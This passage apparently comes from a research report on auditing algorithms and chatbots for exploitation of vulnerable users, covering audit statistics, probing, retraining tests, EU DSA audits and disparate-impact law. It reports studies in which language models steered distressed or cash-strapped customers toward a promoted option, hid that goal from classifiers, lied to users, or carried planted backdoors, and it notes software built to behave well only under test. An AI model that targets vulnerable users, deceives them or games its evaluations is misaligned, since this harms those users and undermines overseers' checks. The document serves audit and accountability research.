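With the betting app, an auditor could compare donors with themselves. Suppose 200 customers who chase losses donate their betting histories and notifications, which show that they get a late offer on 60% of nights when they are down more than $200 and on 10% of winning nights. Differences in income or personality can't explain this gap, because the same people are in both groups. The model might be responding to large deposits rather than losses, but the auditor could check by comparing only nights with similar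 deposits. If the gap remained, it would be strong evidence that the app treats customers differently when they are losing, though not that the offers raised deposits.

### Working backwards from what a chatbot does

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a score that would explain observed behaviour, reversing the usual process of finding behaviour that earns a given score. Chu and colleagues applied it to about 47,000 turns of conversation, some from the donated records and the rest from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had given the model a memory of earlier conversations and only minimal instructions.

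They first sorted every turn into categories:

| What the user expresses | How the chatbot responds |
|---|---|
| Distress with an outside cause, such as a death | Sets a boundary, pushes back or refers the user elsewhere |
| Distress with no outside cause, such as hopelessness | Expresses care for the user |
| A request for help with a personal problem | Gives advice |
| A significant belief about the world | Asks a follow-up question |
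| Nothing vulnerable | Affirms the user's feelings |
| | Agrees with the user's belief |
| | Does something else |

Two of the researchers developed these categories over ten rounds of coding, using 1,000 turns. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled everything. To check its labels, the two researchers labelled 300 exchanges themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.66 between the two researchers, and 0.70 and 0.59 between Gemini and each of them, so Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Gemini identified follow-up questions well, but it missed about two-thirds of the replies that set a boundary, pushed back or made a referral.

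The next step was to count how users' states changed after each kind of reply, for example how often a distressed user was still distressed after getting advice. The method then gives each of the 35 combinations of user state, s, and reply, a, a reward. From these it calculates Q(s, a), the long-run value of that reply, including the rewards expected later in the conversation. It assumes that the chatbot usually, but not always, picks the more valuable reply:

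π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of reply a to a user in state s. If advice to a distressed user has value 2 and a follow-up question has value 1, advice is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the question. The computer adjusts the rewards until the predicted replies match the real ones as closely as possible.

Chu and colleagues' method finds an "effective reward", which summarises how the finished system behaves, including its safety layers and instructions. They warn that it can't recover the platform's training objective. A chatbot might ask many questions because its makers rewarded long conversations, because users liked being asked, or because someone instructed it to. The transcripts could look the same in all three cases, so the method can't prove that a company's objective led its system to exploit people.

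When Chu and colleagues tested the method on held-out conversations, it predicted replies about as well as a table of how often each reply followed each user state. It did clearly better only where there was little data. A model that also took account of the chatbot's previous reply beat both. A court could get most of the same evidence from the table, which is easier to explain and to test in cross-examination.

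### What the chatbots did with distressed users

When users expressed distress with no outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. Part of the difference may come from the users, because the GPT-4.1 conversations took place in an experiment and the others in ordinary life.

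GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of asking a distressed user a follow-up question fell by 6.5 points a week when the distress had an outside cause and by 8.3 points when it didn't. When there was no outside cause, the probability of a reply that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by 3.7 points a week. Only 8% of that rise came from challenges to what the user had said, and the rest came from boundaries and referrals.

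The mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, so a change in how often people were distressed doesn't explain the decline. People may still have described their distress differently as they got used to the chatbot. A simpler analysis also found the decline for distress with an outside cause. For the other kind of distress, it found a decline that wasn't statistically significant.

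The comparisons between risk groups are closest to the question of exploitation, and they are also the least certain:

- When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness.
- Replika did nearly the opposite. It was 26 points more likely to ask high-risk users a question when their distress had no outside cause, and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs.
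- Replika users who felt strongly attached to their chatbot got more advice about distress with an outside cause, by 28 points.
- Character.AI's replies to distress didn't differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk users.

Chu and colleagues call all these results exploratory. They made 518 comparisons between groups of users. Only five passed their strictest statistical test, and those five concerned what people talked about, not how vulnerable they were.

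Even if the GPT-4.1 result holds up, it may not be evidence of exploitation. Chu and colleagues consider follow-up questions helpful because these keep people thinking through a problem instead of brooding on it. But questions also prolong a conversation, so training a chatbot to maximise time spent would probably make it ask more of them and give it little incentive to send people elsewhere. The study didn't measure whether people felt better or worse afterwards.

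### Using an audit in a legal case

Each method fills a different gap in a claim:

| What a claimant needs to show | Scripted accounts | Donated records | Policy inferred from replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system responds differently to signs of vulnerability | Yes, with good control over the cause | Yes, but vulnerable people may also act differently | Yes, with the same weakness |
| The users were vulnerable | No | Yes, if they answered questionnaires | Only if the records include this |
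| The system harmed them | No | Only with follow-up and a fair comparison | No |
| The treatment raised the objective | No | Rarely, because donors have no counterfactual | No |

An audit is most useful where the law concerns risk rather than injury, as Article 34 of the DSA does. If an auditor with 30 accounts can find a pattern in a week, a platform will struggle to explain why its own risk report missed it. In a negligence case, the low cost of the test helps show that a reasonable company would have run it. Sending the results to the company also puts it on notice.

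An American unfairness case needs more than a sock-puppet audit, because the audit's scripted accounts can't show that a consumer was injured. The Federal Trade Commission could add donated records and medical or financial evidence, but it would still have to connect what the system showed people to what they then did. The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation present the same difficulty.

### Asking for data under Article 40

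Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

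The second route matters more for proving exploitation, because records of which users saw what are not public. It opened on October 28, 2025, and Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied that day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They were refused on February 19, 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of seven conditions. One was proof that the applicants were university researchers, which failed because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They had applied in the Netherlands, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok, like most of the largest platforms, has its EU base in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security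 staff from the start.

National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access but the process was improving.

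Even a smooth data-request process would suit this subject poorly. Researchers may request only data that is necessary and proportionate, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that outsiders may not know enough about a platform's data to specify what they need. If a model has learned a pattern that nobody inside the company has noticed, an outsider can hardly name the records that would reveal it in advance. A sock-puppet audit could help by giving researchers something specific to ask about.

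Article 40 also doesn't apply to the betting app or small chatbot companies, because it covers only the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT now falls under the DSA's rules for the largest services. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the EU has designated it as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

### Terms of service and threats to sue

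Most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, so a sock-puppet audit usually breaks a contract. In Europe, the DSA limits how far a company can rely on such terms. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing research on public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that platforms may not use contracts to stop qualified researchers from scraping (automatically copying pages), or charge them prohibitive prices. The decision also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which platforms have used to refuse data requests, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

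American researchers have less protection. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms to test it for discrimination isn't a crime under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of it. A judge dismissed the suit the following year, but a small research group may not be able to afford to defend itself in such a case.

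Companies can also withdraw access they once offered. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers, such as the time limits in Meta's settlement with the American states, work. Researchers other than the settlement's own auditor would have to rely on fake accounts, volunteers and whatever data Meta agrees to release.

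## What can an auditor show with access to the model and its logs?

An auditor with access to the betting app's model and records can prove three things that an outsider can only suspect: the model reacts to losing streaks, its offers raise deposits most among people who chase losses, and training on deposits produced this behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments, and the firm has probably already run some of them for its own purposes. Examining the model's internal workings helps less than one might expect. European law already gives auditors this kind of access to the largest platforms, but the published audits make little use of it.

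### Four questions about a model

In 2023 Carroll and colleagues observed that even people with internal access had no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation. That still seems to be true, so an auditor has to combine several kinds of test. Strümke and colleagues organise them around four questions:

1. Do the training data contain enough information about the vulnerability?
2. Does the model systematically treat vulnerable people differently?
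3. Has the model built an internal representation of the vulnerability?
4. Does the model give a lot of weight to inputs associated with the vulnerability?

The question about data is the easiest, and a "no" would end the inquiry, because a model can't add information to what it receives. If V is a person's vulnerability, X is their record and f(X) is the model's output, then

I(V; f(X)) ≤ I(V; X)

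where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. But the answer will rarely be no. The betting app's record of hours and losses, for example, reveals a good deal about who is chasing losses. A "yes" shows only that the model could have learned about the vulnerability.

The auditor can test whether the model treats vulnerable people differently by running it on people she knows are vulnerable and on a control group, then comparing the scores. Or she can train a second model to detect the vulnerability and check whether the suspect model picks out the same people. Either method gives her only a correlation, and she would still need to compare customers with similar deposits.

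To examine the role of inputs, an auditor can use software such as SHAP and LIME, which estimates how much each input moved a particular prediction. A psychologist can then judge whether the influential inputs are signs of a vulnerability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different methods can give substantially different results for the same case, and that some highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive. In the betting app, the hour, the number of bets and the evening's losses all rise together, so a firm could probably find a method that attributes most of the prediction to the hour.

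### What a probe can find

To test whether the model internally represents loss-chasing, an auditor can use a simple classifier called a probe. The auditor runs data on customers labelled as loss-chasers or not through the model, records the numbers in one of its inner layers, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart using only those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about chasing losses.

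A network can encode information without using it. The betting model, for example, might encode a losing streak merely because it summarises recent bets. Strümke and colleagues think one can assume that a model uses information if it appears in a late layer or throughout the model. Barez and colleagues reject this inference, and they have the better argument.

A complicated probe can also mislead, because it may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's representations. It may even appear to extract the answer from random noise. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the fact is absent, since the model may represent it in a form the probe can't read.

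An auditor may also have trouble detecting a condition that affects only one customer in fifty, because a probe needs enough examples to train on. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trained probes for 13 user attributes inside three open language models. Depending on the model, it left out three to six of the 44 possible attribute values because too few training examples had them.

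Probes are still promising as alarms. Williams and colleagues compare their chatbot's selective behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that only certain cues trigger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on models with deliberately planted backdoors. A simple probe detected the triggered behaviour almost perfectly, even though its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It is unclear whether this would work on targeting that a model learned on its own, because a planted backdoor may leave an unusually strong trace.

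### Removing the representation

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed a way to test whether a model uses a fact: delete the fact from the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. If h is the list of numbers in a layer and w is the direction along which the probe reads the fact, the auditor replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This subtracts only the part of h that lies along w. The auditor then runs the rest of the model from h′.

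The difficulty is that deleting anything may damage the model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how badly this can mislead. They took BERT, an older language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy in their test, and deleted its information about fine-grained parts of speech. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions:

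| Method of deletion | Accuracy without parts of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, many repeated deletions | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection, one deletion per category | 65.4% | 93.9% |

Accuracy falls sharply under the older method, but random deletions do even more harm, so the fall does not prove that the model relies on grammar. Mean projection gives a much clearer result. Restoring the correct labels to the model brought accuracy back to 96.8%, which confirms that the missing grammar had caused most of the drop.

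An auditor of the betting app should therefore report how often the model sends late offers to losing customers under four conditions. Suppose it normally sends them to 60% of these customers. The share falls to 14% when the auditor deletes the model's representation of the losing streak, is 59% when she deletes random directions instead, and returns to 58% when she restores the representation. These results would be good evidence that the model acts on losing streaks. If the share had stayed at 60% throughout, the firm still couldn't claim that the model ignores losing streaks, because the model might represent the same information elsewhere.

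She can also run the reverse test by copying the losing-streak component from the model's processing of one customer's record into its processing of another's, then checking whether an offer appears. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in language models and found that the direction that best detects a concept differed from the one that best changes the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A weak effect along the probe's direction may therefore understate how much the model uses the information.

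All of this requires a neural network, and many firms choose offers with decision trees, which have no inner layers to probe. Even a perfect result would show only what the model calculates, so a court would still have no evidence that an offer changed anyone's behavior.

### Changing one fact about a customer

A simpler experiment works on any model. The auditor copies a customer's record, changes only the evening's losses, and runs both versions through the model. If adding $300 of losses leads the model to make an offer it otherwise wouldn't, while past deposits and the hour stay the same, the firm can no longer say that the model merely favours big depositors. The copies have to be plausible, because a model may respond unpredictably to a record no real customer could have, such as one with heavy losses but no bets.

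Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with language models. They wrote 540 everyday decisions for a company's chat assistant, each with two options, and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended without instructions to favor either. They then instructed the assistant to promote the other option. In one example, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Each customer's message had two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now".

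Judges, themselves AI models, labelled 619,600 replies for whether they used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the promoted option. The researchers measured targeting as a difference between two differences:

τ = (vulnerable, with goal − vulnerable, no goal) − (control, with goal − control, no goal)

Subtracting the control group removes any general increase in pushiness. When the nine open models had an openly stated goal, τ was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. It was slightly negative for customers who said they didn't understand the product, and about zero for those with nobody to talk to. The models varied widely. The newest Gemini model had a τ of about 20 points for both distress and money trouble, GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money trouble less than those without it, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the goal.

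The experimenters told the assistant what to sell, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to target people on their own. But an auditor could use the same formula for learned behaviour by replacing "with goal" and "no goal" with "after training" and "before training". If training raises harmful replies from 5% to 40% for vulnerable profiles and from 4% to 6% for their controls, τ is 35 − 2 = 33 points.

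Jiang and colleagues' results also show how much access helps. They trained classifiers to detect exploitation from conversations alone, and the better ones were right about 79% of the time from the reply and up to 83% when they also read the customer's message. The classifiers were much worse at telling whether a business had set the goal, and did little better than chance when the assistant had orders to hide it. An auditor who can read the assistant's instructions can check this directly, without a classifier.

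### Reading old experiments again

The betting firm's A/B tests may already contain the best evidence of how its offers affected people. If the firm looked only at the average effect, the auditor can use the same data to calculate the effect separately for people who chase losses.

She needs enough of them. Suppose the firm tested its new model for a month, and the model raised loss-chasers' deposits by $75 each, while individual deposits vary with a standard deviation of $500. If all 100,000 customers took part, each half contained about 1,000 loss-chasers. The standard error of the difference is then

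500 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ $22

and an effect of $75 is more than three times as large, which chance would rarely produce. If only a tenth of the customers took part, each half had 100 loss-chasers and the standard error is about $71. The same $75 could easily be luck. A firm that runs small tests can therefore truthfully report that it found no significant effect on vulnerable customers.

The auditor must also group customers by what they did before the test began. If the new offers turn some people into loss-chasers, grouping by behaviour during the test would mix causes with effects. The drawback of using earlier behaviour is that people who start chasing losses because of the offers are counted as ordinary customers.

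Even without a formal test, the logs may contain an accidental one, because many optimizers occasionally act at random to keep learning. Suppose the model withheld the offer on a random 10% of losing nights, and customers deposited $15 on average on those nights and $24 on the rest. The offer then added $9. If the chance of an offer varied from night to night, the auditor can correct for this by weighting each night by one divided by the probability of what the model did, provided the firm recorded that probability. If the model always sent the offer, the auditor can't tell from the logs what would have happened without it.

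None of these calculations proves harm unless the firm also recorded the right outcomes. Deposits are an obvious thing to record, but net losses, failed payments and requests to close an account would be more useful to a court. The verdict also depends on which alternative system the test used for comparison.

### Training the model again

An auditor can test whether the objective caused the late-night offers by retraining the model on the same data and changing only the objective, for example by giving no credit for deposits that a customer makes within a few hours of a heavy loss. If the retrained model stops making the offers, the old objective produced them.

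Training involves chance, so one run with each objective isn't enough. Suppose she trains five models on the old objective and five on the new one, and every old-objective model sends more late offers to losing customers than any new-objective model does. If the objective made no difference, all 252 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five would be equally likely, so the probability of this result would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

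The auditor should also check what replaces the old behaviour. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model stopped lying about bookings and discouraged users from making them instead. Similarly, if a betting model no longer gets credit for deposits made after heavy losses, it might send its offers just before those losses. A pattern that survives retraining may still be partly due to the objective, because the new score may reward the same conduct less directly.

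This test is expensive for a large chatbot, though a firm could try it on a smaller model first. Ten training runs of a betting model with a few dozen inputs might take an afternoon.

### Finding the 2%

Auditors usually check a sample, and a random sample is a poor way to find harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and get harmful advice in 60% of conversations, while other users get it in 1%. The overall rate is

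0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.18%

A random sample of 500 conversations, one per user, contains about 10 with vulnerable users. The auditor can expect 6 harmful conversations among those 10 and 5 among the other 490. Unless she knows which users are vulnerable, she sees 11 harmful conversations in 500, which looks like an ordinary error rate. If she instead samples 100 vulnerable users and 100 others, she can expect 60 harmful conversations in the first group and 1 in the second.

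Some groups are much smaller than 2%. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A random sample of 500 users would probably include at most one of them, and an auditor would have to draw about 67,000 to find 100.

A rough label for vulnerability can be enough to detect strong targeting, but it will badly understate the harm to each vulnerable person. Suppose a screening tool catches 80% of vulnerable users but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about a quarter of the people it flags are then vulnerable, so the harmful rate among flagged people is 15.5%, compared with 60% among vulnerable people. That is still far above the 1.3% among people it didn't flag.

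The opposite error is to find exploitation where there is none. If an auditor tests 40 groups that the system treats no differently, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, she can expect two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. She can lower the accepted risk for each test to 0.125% (5% divided by 40), or choose a few groups in advance and confirm any finding on data she hasn't yet looked at. A difference of 60 to 1 would still be statistically significant with any of these precautions.

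### Who is vulnerable?

Most of these methods need sensitive labels. For example, checking whether a model exploits gambling disorder requires knowing who has the disorder. Strümke and colleagues regard collecting, storing and using such data as too risky to justify the likely gain, even though three of their own methods depend on it. They also argue that models that identify vulnerable people by accident are more dangerous than models that researchers build to detect vulnerability, but they do not say who should build and hold these detectors.

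One proposal is to use synthetic data, meaning invented people that researchers generate from psychological descriptions. This protects everybody's privacy and works well for paired profiles, where the auditor wants to know only how the model responds. It can't show how real people respond to the model. Invented gamblers also chase losses only in the ways their author expects, so the auditor will miss a model that exploits a pattern the author hasn't noticed.

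Another partial answer is to let a trusted auditor see data that the firm and the public don't. A clinic could recruit consenting patients and give the auditor their account numbers. She would match these to the firm's logs and publish only group totals. A betting company already has an even simpler label for vulnerability, because some customers eventually ask to be blocked. The auditor can look back at how the model treated them in the months before they asked, though this misses vulnerable customers who never did.

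Strümke and colleagues think only regulators and supervisors can demand access to proprietary models. For the largest platforms, the EU has extended that access to private auditors.

### What European auditors may ask for

The detailed rules for the yearly independent audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). On paper, they allow nearly everything described so far:

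- The platform must give auditors all the data they need, including personal data, and access to its staff, IT systems and test environments.
- Samples should reflect personalisation, and auditors should consider vulnerable groups and minors where appropriate.
- Auditors must examine whether the platform tested its assumptions about a risk with the groups that the risk affects most.
- When they assess a safeguard, auditors must compare the risk before and after the platform introduced it.

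Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. The regulation is weakest on testing, because it requires tests of an algorithm's compliance only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. An auditor who finds the platform's paperwork convincing can therefore skip them.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined most of the audit reports published in late 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. In its audit of YouTube, the accounting firm EY wrote that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design and operation of the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY's contract with Meta also ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY checked Facebook largely against the wording of the law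 and Meta's definitions.

As a result, EY raised no problem with a non-personalised feed on Facebook and Instagram that didn't stay switched on, as Holznagel noticed. An Amsterdam court later ordered Meta to stop resetting the same setting.

Auditors also skipped duties that the Commission was investigating, because they said the investigation might turn up contrary evidence. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. In 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken those duties. FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed the same duties despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only company to receive a negative opinion on the systemic risk duties in the first round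 of audits.

### How auditors checked sensitive advertising

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. On the ban on advertising that uses sensitive data, the auditors relied on three kinds of check:

| Platform | What the auditor relied on |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Advertisers can't select sensitive categories |
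| Facebook and Instagram | A contract makes the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign |
| TikTok | The system blocks advertisements that contain forbidden keywords |

None of these would detect an advertising model that had inferred which users were depressed. YouTube's auditors wrote that the platform distinguished children from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure. Meta's auditors accepted the ages that users stated.

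TikTok's auditors were the most candid, saying they couldn't establish that changing a setting had properly altered the recommendations throughout the year because they lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted such limits gave negative conclusions, while vaguer claims of success led to positive ones. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and this pattern gives them little reason to want candid ones.

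Relying on a platform's own explanation of its system is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which some accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

In the auditors' defence, the DSA sets no specific threshold of evidence. The standard they follow comes from financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow, but a recommender may change overnight. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that platforms and auditors made up their own definitions and methods, so nobody can compare the results. More detailed rules would make comparison easier, though Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid rules might not suit different platforms or keep up with new systems.

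KPMG, itself one of the auditors, calculates in its *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The figures don't show whether platforms behaved better or auditors asked easier questions. They also don't show that anyone tested for exploitation. Liberties and EPD's *DSA Risk Assessment* found no baselines, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis in the platforms' own risk assessments for civic discourse.

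### Tests by AI companies

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign must evaluate their models for these risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office.

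The code mainly addresses manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a few lonely users doesn't fit that description well, although the code does mention personalised targeting. The code doesn't cover a betting company's small model at all.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025. Its researchers' *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds, as Jiang and colleagues report. A count of manipulative sentences in a chatbot's logs is therefore a poor measure of how the chatbot affected its users.

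In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. In October, it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The same month, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays a user over many turns and another scores the conversation for faults such as flattery and encouraging delusions.

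Tests like these can reveal that a model treats a simulated person badly. They are less likely to reveal that training on users' ratings taught the model to single out a few users. The standard tests that Williams and colleagues used also missed this. To detect it, a laboratory would have to check the model's replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, before and after each round of training on feedback, and report the results separately for vulnerable users.

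### A minimum evidence file

Every method here depends on records that a firm can easily fail to keep. A court or regulator could do a good deal with five of them:

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The exact score in each training run, who approved it and when | What the system gained from its behaviour, and who chose the score |
| Versions | Each deployed model, its instructions, training code and a snapshot of its data | Which policy a customer met, and whether retraining removes the behaviour |
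| Decisions | What the model knew, what it did, how likely it was to do so, and what followed | Different treatment, and its effect where the model sometimes acted at random |
| Experiments | Every A/B test, including abandoned ones, with each customer's group and outcomes | That the system changed what people did |
| Group results | Effects on groups named in advance, with sample sizes and margins of error | Who gained and who lost |

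The file for a betting model would be small. A platform that retrains a huge recommender every day might keep the code, the data and one copy of the model a week, and an auditor could use these to reconstruct the versions in between approximately. The decision records are the most sensitive part because they describe individual people, so the firm should store them separately from names and limit who can open them.

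The firm also has to keep the file long enough. Under the DSA, platforms must preserve the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but in RTM's case against Sky Betting, at least five years passed between the marketing and the first ruling.

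## Who should have to prove what?

A legislature could make exploitation easier to prove by requiring the company to supply some of the evidence. The betting firm has the logs, the old experiments and the model, while its customer has bank statements and phone notifications. There is a good case for making a company hand over and explain its records once somebody has shown a worrying pattern, but a much weaker one for making it prove that it exploits nobody.

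The burden of proof combines the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence is evenly balanced. A law can shift either one alone. In the United States, claimants can usually demand a company's documents once their case survives an early challenge. Claimants in much of continental Europe have had far weaker rights to documents, so requiring companies to produce them would change more there.

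### Borrowing from discrimination law

American discrimination law has long dealt with harm that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they predicted who would do the job well. The Court held that the law covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote this disparate impact test into the employment statute in 1991. It has three steps:

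1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes worse results for a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The statute normally requires workers to identify the practice that hurt them, but if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice. This exception suits a learned model because a claimant could challenge the policy without finding the numbers inside it that produce the harm.

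In the betting app, the new model adds $900 a year to the deposits of each customer who regularly chases losses and $10 to everyone else's. If those figures come from an experiment, they should satisfy the first step. A bare difference in deposits wouldn't, because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. The firm would then argue that well-timed bonuses please most of its customers. The claimant could answer with a model retrained to get no credit for deposits made soon after heavy losses. Suppose the two models compare like this:

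| Model | Extra deposits from 2,000 loss-chasers | Extra deposits from 98,000 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $1.80 million | $0.98 million | $2.78 million |
| Retrained | $0.10 million | $0.93 million | $1.03 million |

The retrained model keeps about 95% of the gain from ordinary customers, but the firm will say it is a poor alternative because it brings in 63% less. Unlike an employer, who loses nothing by dropping a pointless diploma requirement, the betting firm would lose most of its gain. So the test works here only if the law does not count money made from the exploited decisions as a legitimate business need. Section 5(n) of the FTC Act already has a rule of this kind, under which only benefits to consumers and competition count.

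A customer also can't retrain a model she doesn't have. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues, argues that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to search for less harmful models themselves. Many different models usually predict about equally well, so a company that has never looked for alternatives can't know that it needed the model it chose.

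The main objection is that vulnerability differs from race. An employer can usually be expected to hire people of different races at similar rates, but people who chase losses will deposit more than others under any system, even a harmless one. So a disparity in deposits is no sign of wrongdoing. Somebody has to compare the effects of the offers instead, and show that the extra deposits hurt the people who made them. Courts would also need a definition of the group, and a firm could dispute whether three bad nights a month make someone a loss-chaser.

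The federal government has turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. That December the Justice Department removed it from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal the 1991 statute, so workers can still sue their employers. But the FTC is very unlikely to build a new theory of exploitation on a test that the White House has told agencies to abandon.

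### Checking conduct instead of agreement

Price-fixing law has a similar gap. American courts generally require an agreement between sellers, so sellers who arrive at high prices without communicating break no law. In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to do this by themselves. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging each algorithm's conduct by a statistical test of the data it logs in normal operation, so that nobody has to prove an agreement. They prefer this to inspecting source code, which reveals little about how a neural network behaves, and to trying the algorithm on simulated inputs, which may not resemble the real market. A company can also design software to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

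The test measures calibrated regret. It takes all the occasions on which a seller charged a given price and estimates how much more it would have earned by charging some other price on those occasions. In symbols,

regret = max over σ of the average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)]

where p is the price charged in each round, u is the profit from a price in that round, and σ is a rule for swapping prices, such as "whenever you charged 60 cents, charge 52 instead". A seller that competes has little regret, because it already does about as well as it can against its rivals' prices. A seller that colludes passes up profitable price cuts.

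Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, whose goods are each worth a random amount between $0 and $1 to each buyer. The sellers' costs are 10 and 20 cents, and they charge about 50 and 55 cents if they compete, or about 60 and 66 if they collude. At 60 cents, the cheaper seller attracts about 34% of buyers and makes 17.1 cents per buyer who visits the market. With its rival still at 66, it could charge 52 cents, attract 42% of buyers and make 17.7. Its regret is therefore about 0.6 cents per visitor, and if it keeps passing up that gain for thousands of rounds, it isn't competing.

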